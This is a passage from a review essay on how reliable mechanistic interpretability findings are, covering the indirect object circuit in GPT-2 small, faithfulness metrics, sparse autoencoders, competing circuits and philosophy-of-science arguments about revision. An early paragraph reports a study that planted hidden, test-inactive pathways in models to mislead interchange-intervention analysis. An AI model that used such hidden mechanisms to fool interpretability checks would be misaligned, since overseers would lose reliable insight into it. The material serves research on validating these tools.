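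It is less clear how often researchers are misled in practice. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in copies of GPT-2 small and three larger models. The pathways were inactive on every test sentence, so the models' behaviour did not change. When the pathways caused unusual activity in individual neurons, at least 81 percent of DAS's successful patches in a task of choosing "he" or "she" worked mainly through them.

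Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8 percent of successful patches in the unmodified GPT-2 small depended on neurons being outside their usual range. This is reassuring, but they patched only the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had recommended working because illusions are less likely there. Liu and Chen's check also did little better than chance on the pronoun task in GPT-2 small when a planted pathway kept every neuron within its usual range.

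The risk grows as the search allows more kinds of maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, a search that allows arbitrary nonlinear maps can match any algorithm to any network. In its experiments, such searches almost perfectly matched an algorithm for the indirect object task to networks with random weights.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues also found that heads 8.6 and 8.10 matter most in layer 8 for passing on the position, as Wang and colleagues had reported. But patching along a direction in those two heads changed the answer less than 20 percent of the time, compared with about 48 percent for the layer's whole attention output. Other heads in the layer seem to contribute too, which extends the account of the S-inhibition heads. The measure counts only changed answers, so it cannot quantify each head's contribution.

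### One circuit with many scores

In the best-known measurement, the circuit recovers 87 percent of the model's lead. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, kept the circuit and the weights the same and changed only how they measured the recovery.

| Change to the original method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole heads | Much higher |
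| Replace activations with those from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token, including where the circuit says a head is active only at certain tokens | Lower |
| Compute the average activation from more sentences | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence before averaging | Much higher |

The same circuit scored above 100 percent or below zero, depending on these choices. A score above 100 percent means that the circuit gives the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model does, and a negative score means that it ranks the wrong name higher. Wang and colleagues had described specific connections at specific tokens, so ablating individual connections at individual tokens is the closest match to their hypothesis. The median score with that method was well over 100 percent.

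The last row of the table depends only on whether the averaging is done before or after the percentage is calculated. Suppose the model's lead is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's lead is 3 and 2. The average lead is 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit scores 100 percent. If each sentence is scored separately, the scores are 75 and 200 percent, which average 137.5 percent. When the model's lead on a sentence is close to zero, the percentage can be enormous, and Miller and colleagues found a few sentences with scores in the tens of thousands.

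Some of the choices also change what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes what share of the letters so far are "x". One connection carries only the position of each letter. Positions are the same for every input, so replacing this signal with the one from another input changes nothing, and the circuit can leave the connection out. Replacing the signal with zero destroys the position information, so the circuit has to include the connection. Similarly, zero ablation in the name task tests whether the circuit can compute that a name should come next, while an average over similar sentences already supplies that information.

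These results show that "87 percent faithful" means little without a description of the ablation, but they give no reason to think that the name movers or S-inhibition heads work differently than reported. The claim that the circuit reproduces the model also holds much better on average than for individual sentences. Even with one fixed method, scores for the middle half of the sentences spanned up to 50 percentage points.

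A sensitive faithfulness score could still be useful if it ranked circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this by swapping some of a published circuit's connections for others without changing its size. They measured how often each version gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts, and checked whether the version with the better faithfulness score also agreed with the full model more often.

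For the indirect object task, the score ranked the worse of two edited circuits higher in 6.1 percent of comparisons when the ablation used activations from other sentences, and in 24.7 percent when it used averages. When one of the two was the published circuit, the rate with averages was 33.9 percent, and the higher-ranked circuit agreed with the model an average of 6.6 percentage points less often than the other. This is probably because ablation also changes the inputs to the components left in the circuit. When the researchers restored some of the original signals in 100 persistent cases across several tasks and models, the score ranked the better circuit higher in 96.

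The published circuit gave the same answer as the model on 99 percent of new prompts. This is much better than the 87 percent figure suggests, but matching the model's answers is also an easier test, because the model nearly always chooses the right name and the circuit only has to do the same. The agreement figures also come from ablated circuits, so they aren't a completely independent standard.

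### Statistical tests of circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single score with tests that a circuit can pass or fail. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

- Equivalence: the circuit should do better than the full model about as often as it does worse, within 10 percentage points of half the time.
- Independence: once the circuit has been removed, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model does.
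- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing a connection that the researchers had added at random.

They tested six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit is known for certain. Two came from small trained transformers. One of these was an induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, and the other fills in variable names in Python documentation. The last two, from GPT-2 small, were the indirect object circuit and a "greater-than" circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

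| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two GPT-2 small circuits did much better when Shi and colleagues compared them with random circuits instead of an ideal. Both were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections, and removing either did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size. But the damage measure has problems, because when they used activations from altered sentences, removing the whole model did less damage than removing either circuit.

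The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does worse than the model, not by how much, so a circuit whose lead was 0.01 below the model's on every prompt would fail it completely. Failing it therefore adds little to the 87 percent result. The failure on independence is more informative, because it means that something outside the circuit still carries information about the task. Wang and colleagues' own completeness test had also suggested this.

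When Shi and colleagues tested the circuits for minimality, they could remove about 20 percent of the indirect object circuit's connections, and about 50 percent of the greater-than circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. For the indirect object circuit, they used Conmy and colleagues' list of connections, which links whole classes of heads. Some of that circuit's surplus therefore probably comes from the list and not from the 2022 study.

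Together, the tests show that the published circuit is not an exact and self-contained copy of the mechanism, but they support the weaker claim that it contains much of what matters for the task. None of the tests depends on the roles that Wang and colleagues gave the heads, so the results are not evidence for or against those roles.

### Prompts that should break the algorithm

Wang and colleagues' three-step algorithm removes any name that appears more than once and outputs what is left. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues wrote prompts on which this algorithm should fail. In the first variant, the sentence "Mary was happy" comes just before John gives the drink. Both names appear twice, so the algorithm removes both and has nothing to output. In a second variant, Mary also sits on a bench, so her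 name appears three times. If the model suppressed the most repeated name, it would answer "John".

GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary" in both cases, though less strongly:

| Prompt | Model's lead for "Mary" | Original circuit's lead | New circuit's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

With a lead of 2.12, the model would give "Mary" a probability of about 89 percent if it had to choose between the two names. The 2022 study had used similar prompts to provoke errors, but it emphasised the failures and did not run the circuit on those prompts.

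The original circuit does better than the model on both variants because of how the test works. The test ablates every path outside the circuit, so the heads that detect repeated names receive information from the second "John" but not from the second "Mary". This in effect determines which name the circuit suppresses. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking" (S2 is the second mention of the subject, John). Head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the repeated "John" and the repeated "Mary" in the full model, but attends more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit.

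The high scores of the original circuit are therefore an artefact of the evaluation. To find out what the model does on the new prompts, Nainani and colleagues repeated the 2022 study's path patching on them. They found the same 26 heads and all 110 of the original connections, counted more coarsely than in the other studies. The only additions were connections from the extra mentions of "Mary", 10 for the first variant and 20 for the second. With these, the circuit recovered 77 percent of the model's lead on the first variant and 79 percent on the second. Because the search used the same method as the original one, it could have missed the same things, but it covered every head in the model and added none.

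This result extends the circuit and refutes the algorithm as a general description of the model. Removing the repeated name gives the right answers on the original sentences. On the new ones, the model detects both repetitions and still suppresses "John" more, so the "removal" in the algorithm must be a matter of degree. The three steps don't explain how the model weighs one repeated name against another.

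Nainani and colleagues have a partial explanation. The S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend mainly to the repeated "John" even in the full model. The model also does better when "Mary" comes first, and head 2.2, a previous token head, responds more strongly to whichever name comes first. They leave a detailed study of this choice to later work.

A simpler rule, avoiding the most recent name, could also explain part of the result. "John" is the last name before the blank in all of these prompts, so a model following that rule would always answer "Mary". The rule can't be the whole mechanism, because the lead falls when "Mary" appears more often. Testing sentences in which "Mary" is the last name, such as one ending "John smiled at Mary and gave a drink to", would help separate the effects of repetition and recency.

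## GPT-2 small, 2024 to 2026: smaller units, several possible circuits and unexplained errors

Wang and colleagues found that the position of the repeated name matters more than twice as much as the name itself, but they did not find how the model encodes that position. They studied whole attention heads, and a single head can carry several signals at once. From 2024, researchers split GPT-2 small's heads and MLP layers into smaller parts.

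### Before or after "and"

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on each of the model's 12 attention layers. Each SAE takes as input the concatenated outputs of all the heads in its layer, so every feature can be traced to the heads that produce it.

Layer 5 contains three of the circuit's four induction heads. When Kissane and colleagues removed this layer's SAE features one at a time, three features clearly affected the right name's lead. All three were active on repeated names, but they differed in whether the first mention came before or after the word "and". In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the first "John" comes after "and". If the sentence began "When John and Mary", it would come before. The "position" signal could therefore be this distinction rather than a place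 in the sentence or the distance between the two mentions.

They tested this without the SAEs, by patching the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John". One set of altered sentences had different names and extra words at the start and between the two mentions, but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93 percent of its lead, on a scale where 0 percent is the lead with these outputs set to zero. Another set changed only "and" to "alongside", and the model kept 43 percent.

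These tests give a convincing new description of the position signal, but the 43 percent that remains is too much to claim that the signal depends solely on "and". The names can't explain much of that remainder, because replacing them had so little effect in the first test. The model may treat "alongside" as a weak substitute for "and", or it may use another cue.

The SAEs also suggest that about 90 percent of the model's heads have more than one role. The team inspected the ten features that each of the 144 heads contributed to most, and found only 14 heads whose features were all closely related. Head 10.2, one of the backup name movers, also copies digits (as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8") and helps complete web addresses. Ablating it did more damage on each of these two tasks than ablating any other head in its layer. "Backup name mover" therefore describes what head 10.2 does in one kind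 of sentence. The 90 percent figure is less certain than the finding about head 10.2, since it depends on a person's judgement of ten features per head.

Some heads that seem to do the same job are specialised. Induction heads 5.1 and 5.5 both continue repeated text, but 5.1 mostly does so only when at least two tokens match. When Kissane and colleagues shortened longer matches to a single token, the average attention from 5.1 to the expected next token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the average for 5.5 remained at 0.43. In the Mary and John sentences only the name repeats, which may be why 5.5 is in the published circuit and 5.1 is not.

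### How an MLP layer compares years

The indirect object circuit consists almost entirely of attention heads. The greater-than circuit, which completes a range of years with a later year, also depends on MLP layers. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) found that the model's last MLP layers raise the probability of years after the start year.

SAEs are awkward for explaining such a layer, because they describe its activations but not the calculation between input and output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders instead. A transcoder receives the same input as an MLP layer and learns to predict its output, using many more hidden units than the layer has but keeping few of them active at a time. Each unit, or feature, has an input direction e that determines when it is active and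 an output direction d that it adds to the residual stream. The direct contribution of feature i to a later feature j is

(activation of i) × (dᵢ · eⱼ).

Only the earlier feature's activation depends on the sentence. If dᵢ · eⱼ is 0.5, an activation of 4 always adds 2 to the later feature's input. The strength of the connection between two SAE features on either side of an MLP layer, by contrast, can change from one sentence to the next.

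Dunefsky and colleagues applied transcoders to 100 sentences, one for each start year from 1700 to 1799. They confirmed the earlier study's finding that head 9.1 passes information about the start year to the MLP in layer 10. They also described that MLP's behavior more simply. Its most important features each respond to a range of start years and raise the scores of the years that follow.

To compare features with neurons, they ranked both by how much they varied across the sentences and kept only the top few. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, and matching that took many more neurons. But performance dropped sharply when they added the 24th feature, which raises all years about equally. They then showed the results without this feature, which they had excluded because it caused the drop. Even the complete transcoder did not match the original MLP. The route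 through head 9.1 therefore still holds, but the year ranges are only an approximate new description of the MLP.

### Directions inside one head

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split heads and MLPs without training a dictionary. Singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, writes any weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part reads one direction, writes another, and has a strength σ. The matrices that control a GPT-2 small head have about 64 parts each. Ahmad and colleagues learned a setting between 0 and 1 for every part. Their method rewarded settings that preserved the model's predictions while turning off as many parts as possible. The parts that were off received signals from altered sentences.

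For the indirect object task, they kept about 9 percent of the parts, and the reduced model gave the same answer as the original 77 percent of the time. They describe the loss on the greater-than task as minimal, but the reduced and original models gave the same answer only 33 percent of the time. Many years are valid answers to a greater-than sentence, so exact agreement is a demanding standard. Even so, agreement this low means the retained parts don't determine which year the model chooses.

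Ahmad and colleagues then examined head 9.6, one of the three main name movers. One direction in the head separates names from actions. In a sentence about Jerry and Mary, it scored "Jerry" at +2.87 and "went" at −4.33. Another direction responds to names, often more strongly at the first mention, and a third picks out the first token of any text. These findings could extend the account of head 9.6, but the researchers acknowledge that they have not established the causal role of each direction.

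### No standard list of features

A singular value decomposition gives essentially the same directions every time, though the model's own features may not lie along them. SAEs are fitted to the data, but the directions they find vary from one SAE to another.

Some researchers had hoped that SAEs would produce a complete list of a model's smallest features. Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAE features are complete and whether they are the smallest units. When features from a larger SAE were inserted into a smaller one, some only replaced features the smaller SAE already had, but others improved its performance and so must have captured something it had missed. Training another SAE on the larger SAE's directions showed that many of them were combinations of simpler ones, so a larger SAE's features aren't necessarily the smallest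 units. For example, a direction for red triangles might split into one for red and one for triangles.

This matters more for any count of features, or any claim that a certain feature is absent, than for Kissane's result about "and", because the team confirmed that result with altered sentences.

One reason for the disagreement between SAEs may be that some features are not single directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped SAE directions that pointed in similar ways and looked at the activations each group reconstructed. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, they found three circles, with the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order. They count such a circle as a single two-dimensional feature if it can be split neither into two independent parts nor into parts that are never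 active together.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe two clean ways for an SAE to represent a curve. It can use the same few directions for every point, or it can give each stretch of the curve its own direction. In practice, they found that SAEs mix the two, which they call dilution. Two SAEs could therefore divide the week at different places and both reconstruct it well. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of this work, compares single SAE features to blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. Curved features are a plausible explanation for the disagreement between SAEs of GPT-2 small, but the experiments used artificial data and Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model, so they don't show how much of the disagreement these features explain.

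A circle of activations also does not show that every point on it has a meaning. Engels and colleagues used interventions to show that two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, use their circles for calendar arithmetic. They also argued that the circles represent time continuously, because phrases such as "early" and "late" move a day's activation towards those of neighbouring days.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found only small movements of this kind. In Llama-3.1-8B, the time of day shifted a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts. When the team moved an activation around the circle at a constant speed in an early layer, the model's predictions barely changed near each day and then changed rapidly between days. Moving it in a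 late layer produced smoother changes, so a test near the output can make the circle look more continuous than it is.

The week in these models therefore looks more like seven separate states arranged in a ring, unlike the loop of curve orientations in InceptionV1, where a curve can have any angle. Gupta and colleagues also tested Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, but not GPT-2 small. Researchers have observed circles in GPT-2 small's activations, but no intervention has shown that the model uses them.

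### Different circuits for the same task

Which circuit researchers find also depends on how they search. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits that perform the indirect object task but share as few connections as possible. Their method learns which connections to keep. It rewards right answers, a small circuit and poor performance by the rest of the model, and it penalises connections that an earlier circuit has already used. Connections left out of the circuit carry a value of zero.

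They call the model simply GPT-2, but their figures imply about 32,500 possible connections, which fits GPT-2 small. Two of the circuits they found were:

| | First circuit | Second circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the rest of the model | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of the 2,351 that appear in at least one of them. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46, so the overlap is very small, though roughly twice that expected by chance. In 20 searches, the circuits found averaged 99.6 percent accuracy, but only 11 connections appeared in all of them.

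Chen and colleagues then reduced this common core to three connections, which together gave the right answer 86.7 percent of the time. They run from the input to the first MLP layer, from that layer to the values of head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. This is surprising because head 10.7 is the negative name mover that lowers the score of the right answer in the full model.

The likely explanation is that the tiny circuit works differently from the full model. In the tiny circuit, nothing reaches the head's queries or keys, so it should attend equally to every earlier token. A head that lowers the scores of the tokens it attends to would then lower "John" more than "Mary", because "John" appears twice and "Mary" once. In the full model, the same head attends mainly to "Mary". If this is right, a circuit that solves a task on its own may not solve it the way the full model does.

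The three connections are not essential either. When the researchers treated sentences that mention Mary first and sentences that mention John first as separate tasks, they found small, accurate circuits for each without these connections. The connections seemed essential on the full task because removing them from the circuits found earlier cut average accuracy to 52.3 percent, and searches that excluded them found no circuit above 80 percent accuracy.

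Chen and colleagues conclude that each circuit is one of many valid mechanisms, all present and active in normal operation. Their evidence does not fully support calling each circuit a valid mechanism. Every connection is active in the full model, but a set of connections that can produce the right answer alone may have little influence on the answer when the rest of the model is running.

Much of the variety among the circuits comes from rewarding only the choice of the right name. When the researchers did this with another search method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4 percent. When they instead required the circuit to match the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens, the lowest overlap was 34 percent. These circuits had about 500 connections on average, of which 226 appeared in every run.

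These results show that a circuit's high accuracy when run in isolation does not prove that it is the only circuit for the task, or the one the model relies on. They do not refute the evidence that Wang and colleagues obtained by patching individual paths in the full model.

Researchers need a score to choose between several possible circuits, but the worse circuit sometimes gets the better faithfulness score. Geng and colleagues call this an objective-level recovery gap. In their test of edited circuits for the greater-than task, the worse circuit scored better in 4.4 percent of pairs when the ablation used activations from other sentences, and in 53.4 percent when it used zeros. With zeros, the better-scoring circuit was on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate than the other.

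The problem also affected circuits found by automated searches on four tasks in pretrained models, including the indirect object and greater-than tasks. When two circuits from the same method were compared, the worse one got the better score in 13 to 24 percent of pairs, even with activations from other sentences. A better search would not solve this, because the better circuit was already among the candidates.

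### The model's mistakes

Geng and colleagues reported 99 percent agreement for the published indirect object circuit, based on 100 test prompts. GPT-2 small gets about one in a hundred such prompts wrong, so their test provides almost no evidence about errors. Chen's test could not provide any either, because the full model made no mistakes on the prompts in that test.

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, generated 100,000 prompts and found 884 on which the model preferred the wrong name. A circuit that always gave the right name would agree with the model on 99.1 percent of the 100,000 prompts without reproducing any of its errors. They therefore measured agreement separately on the prompts the model gets right and on those it gets wrong, where a circuit agrees only if it makes the same mistake.

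They compared the original circuit with three from automated searches: ACDC, EAP-IG (which estimates each connection's importance from gradients) and Edge Pruning (which learns which connections to switch off). All three searches aimed to match the model's full set of probabilities, including on its errors. With averages as the replacement values, the results were:

| Circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
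|---|---|---|
| Original, 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, about 260 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The original circuit gives the right answer on 85 percent of the prompts that the model gets wrong, so it fails there as an account of how the model behaves. The result depends partly on the ablation method. When the ablation uses activations from other sentences, the original circuit reproduces 40.6 percent of the errors, but its agreement with the model on the other prompts falls to 91.2 percent.

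Zhang and colleagues paired errors with right answers that the model had given by a similarly narrow margin. The original circuit still agreed with the model on 94.9 percent of the right answers and only 14.8 percent of the errors, which suggests that the errors are not simply close calls that any small disturbance could reverse. Giving errors half of the total weight during the search raised ACDC's agreement on them from 9.3 to only 37.0 percent, and lowered its agreement on right answers from 98.7 to 91.0 percent.

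The team then tried to find what the original circuit was missing. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each consisting of one head at one kind of position, such as the last token or the first mention of a name. They selected 63 and tested the result on 26,000 new prompts, which included 225 errors:

| Version of the original circuit | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
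|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.3% | 14.2% |
| With the 63 additions | 98.9% | 75.1% |
| With a constant bias towards the repeated name | 98.9% | 20.4% |

Two comparisons suggest that the additions did more than make the circuit larger or more error-prone. Random additions with a similar structure reproduced between 17 and 41 percent of the errors. The constant bias in the last row reduced the number of right answers by the same amount but reproduced far fewer of the model's particular mistakes.

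With the additions, the circuit reproduced 137 more errors but no longer matched 106 right answers that it had matched before. Overall agreement therefore rose by only 31 prompts in 26,000, or about 0.1 percentage points, so an average score would barely change. The loss was somewhat larger in a further check on 5,200 prompts, where agreement on right answers fell by 0.85 percentage points.

The model makes one of the errors on "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", which it completes with "Courtney". The added heads bring in information from the object, "bone", which changes how the S-inhibition heads read the repeated name. Their output then makes the name movers attend more to "Courtney" and copy it.

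Zhang and colleagues tested this route on all 137 newly reproduced errors. When they gave the original circuit's name movers only the altered signal from the S-inhibition heads, the circuit made the same mistake as the model on 120 of them. They also replaced what the heads read from the object with what they would have read if the word had been "snack", which restored the right answer on 107 prompts. When they repeated this with the S-inhibition heads' output held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so most of the object's influence passes through these heads.

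A second route starts in the first layer, where five of the added heads change how the model represents the right name. The main name movers then retrieve that name less strongly, and the negative name movers suppress it more. Giving the original circuit this altered representation alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

These findings extend the circuit and show that the 26 heads mainly explain the model's successes. The three-step algorithm of 2022 does not use the object, so it could not have predicted that "bone" and "snack" would lead to different names. Zhang and colleagues do not know which property of the word "bone" makes the difference.

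## What a record of revisions can and cannot show

At least one published claim about each of the three networks turned out to be false, and later studies narrowed or re-described many others. One could infer from this record that today's findings about other models will hold up no better. Philosophers of science have argued about a similar inference since the 1980s.

In 1981, Larry Laudan listed theories that had made successful predictions but scientists later rejected. One treated heat as a fluid called caloric, and another held that light travels through an invisible medium called the ether. Such cases are the basis of the pessimistic induction, the argument that if most successful past theories were false, today's successful theories are probably false too.

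John Worrall replied in 1989 that part of a rejected theory often survives. In the 1820s, Augustin Fresnel worked out equations for how much light a surface reflects, assuming that light is a vibration of the ether. Physicists later replaced the ether with the electromagnetic field but kept Fresnel's equations. Worrall concluded that we should trust a successful theory's account of how quantities are related, but not its account of the nature of the things involved.

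If the pessimistic induction holds for interpretability, any part of today's accounts could turn out to be wrong. On Worrall's view, the measured relations should survive while researchers replace the units and labels. The findings on the three networks fit Worrall's view better. The curve neurons' responses to drawn curves, the effects of editing Othello-GPT's internal board representation and the importance of the name movers all held up, while the labels "nonlinear board" and "negative name mover" did not.

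But this comparison supports Worrall's view too easily, because we can call whatever survived "structure" after the fact. A fair test would specify which findings count as relations and which as labels before anyone repeats the experiment. The relations also survive partly because they are such limited claims. A claim like "changing this activation raises that score" is hard to overturn when anyone with the same weights can check it.

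Laudan's argument is also about successful theories, but some of the claims that failed here had never passed a demanding test. The suggestion that dropout causes backup heads, for example, was a guess, so we can learn little from its failure about claims that researchers have tested thoroughly.

### Problems with counting revisions

Three networks are a very small sample. Even if they had been picked at random, finding at least one refuted claim about each would only rule out that fewer than about 37 percent of all well-studied networks have one. If the share were 37 percent, the chance of that result would still be 0.37³, or about 5 percent. Many claims about one network also don't amount to many independent cases.

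Researchers did not choose these three networks at random, either. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the field has not agreed on what a representative sample of language models would be. He examined nine training runs of each of four models, with 14 to 410 million weights, looking for attention heads that attend to the previous token. These heads appeared at a similar point in training, after about 2 billion tokens, but their position in the network varied much more. Some facts about a network therefore generalise better than others. The rate at which findings are revised is even harder to generalise, because it also depends on the researchers and their methods.

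Researchers chose these three networks largely because they are easy to study, which could bias the record in either direction. Early claims about an easy network are more likely to be right, but mistakes are also easier to find. In Othello-GPT, for example, researchers can check claims against the actual state of the board, and GPT-2 small has no equivalent. The record also leaves out errors that nobody has found. If 30 of 100 claims are false, and researchers retest half of the false ones and notice two-thirds of those errors, only ten refutations will appear.

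Selective publication can have the opposite effect and exaggerate the failure rate. Suppose researchers retest 100 claims and overturn 20. If they publish 80 percent of the refutations and 30 percent of the confirmations, readers will see 16 refutations and 24 confirmations, an apparent failure rate of 40 percent instead of the true 20 percent. A bias in this direction is plausible. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) write that replications and negative results in this field often end up in forum posts, chat servers and private messages because researchers get little credit for them.

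The estimate also depends on what counts as a claim. The figures in this table are invented and describe four imaginary papers:

| What counts as a claim | Number of claims | Refuted or narrowed | Revision rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each measurement | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| Each role given to a component | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| Each paper's main conclusion | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| All of these | 54 | 8 | 15% |

If later studies re-described four more of the ten roles and we count this as revision, the revision rate for roles rises from 30 to 70 percent, even though the papers are the same.

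Readers therefore can't use the record to estimate how likely a new finding is to fail. But it shows which mistakes careful researchers have made, and there are theoretical reasons to expect some of those mistakes elsewhere.

### Many explanations for one network

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the available data could in principle determine it uniquely. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual interpretability tests make explanations identifiable in this sense. They trained networks small enough for them to list the possible explanations and check each one.

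Their main example is a small network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 parts of this network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each part as logic gates, and found an average of about 536 per part, or 45,543 in total.

One neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", the neuron computes "or". If we set the cut-off at 1.5, it computes "and". Each such choice multiplies the number of explanations for the whole circuit.

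Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for places in the network that matched it under intervention. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation when they started from circuits, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one match when they started from algorithms.

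These totals exaggerate the problem for larger models in some ways. A part that computes XOR on its own may not be the part the full network relies on. The same caveat applies to the many circuits that Chen and colleagues found for the indirect object task. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so many different explanations can fit it. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. But many explanations still passed the much stricter test of matching the network under intervention. The team also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

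If several explanations pass the same tests, two teams with different search methods will often report different ones, even if neither makes a mistake. A revision that arises this way doesn't show that the later explanation is better. The difference matters a great deal to someone who wants to know which algorithm the model is running, but it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the model, since any of the explanations might do.

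### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis showed "brain activity" related to the people's emotions because it tested a huge number of small regions without correcting for multiple tests. A researcher who runs 1,000 tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, should expect about 50 false alarms.

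*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. Researchers have applied probes, SAEs, circuit searches and causal methods to networks with random weights and obtained plausible explanations. In the paper's own example, a probe classified film reviews as positive or negative better than chance using the activations of an untrained language model.

The probe's answers can still be right, because an untrained network scrambles its input but keeps some of the information in it, including words that reveal the review's tone. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network has learned to recognise tone. The paper distinguishes this mismatch between a measurement and a claim from three other problems: results that vary too much between runs, explanations that fit badly, and several explanations that fit equally well.

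The obvious remedy is to run the same analysis on random networks, which need not take much computation. If the trained network scores higher than all of B random ones, the probability of this happening by chance is at most 1/(B + 1), so twenty random networks are enough to get below 5 percent. But the comparison tests only whether training made a difference, so many wrong explanations of a trained network would also pass.

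### Claims that go beyond the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causality in interpretability, argue that many findings fail to generalise because researchers describe them as a stronger kind of causal claim than their evidence supports. They use three levels from the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests:

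| Level | Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | A probe predicts refusals from a layer's activations | Information about refusal is present in that layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The activations affect refusal on the tested prompts | This is the only mechanism, or it works on new kinds of prompts |
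| Counterfactual | For one harmful prompt that the model answered, a specific change would have made it refuse | The change works for that prompt | The change works for other prompts |

They argue that, by the same reasoning, an SAE or a circuit search can't show that the features or circuit it finds are the only ones.

Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual claims as largely impossible to verify without controlled data. That seems too pessimistic for some of these claims, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't go back and give the same patient a different treatment. It is harder to show that the changed activation represents what the researcher says it does, such as "refusal" and not "mentions of danger", and more runs on the same prompt won't settle that.

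Their scheme helps predict where revisions will occur. Later work on Othello-GPT upheld the finding based on interventions but overturned the probe-based claim that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

### Two accounts of group multiplication

Two teams can reach different conclusions with good evidence on both sides, as happened in a dispute about much simpler networks. These networks learn to combine permutations, or reorderings, of five objects. The 120 possible permutations form what mathematicians call a group. Given two permutations a and b, the network has to output their combination, ab.

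Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network does this by multiplying matrices. Mathematicians can represent each permutation a by a matrix ρ(a) such that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). In this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c the score

score(c) = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹)),

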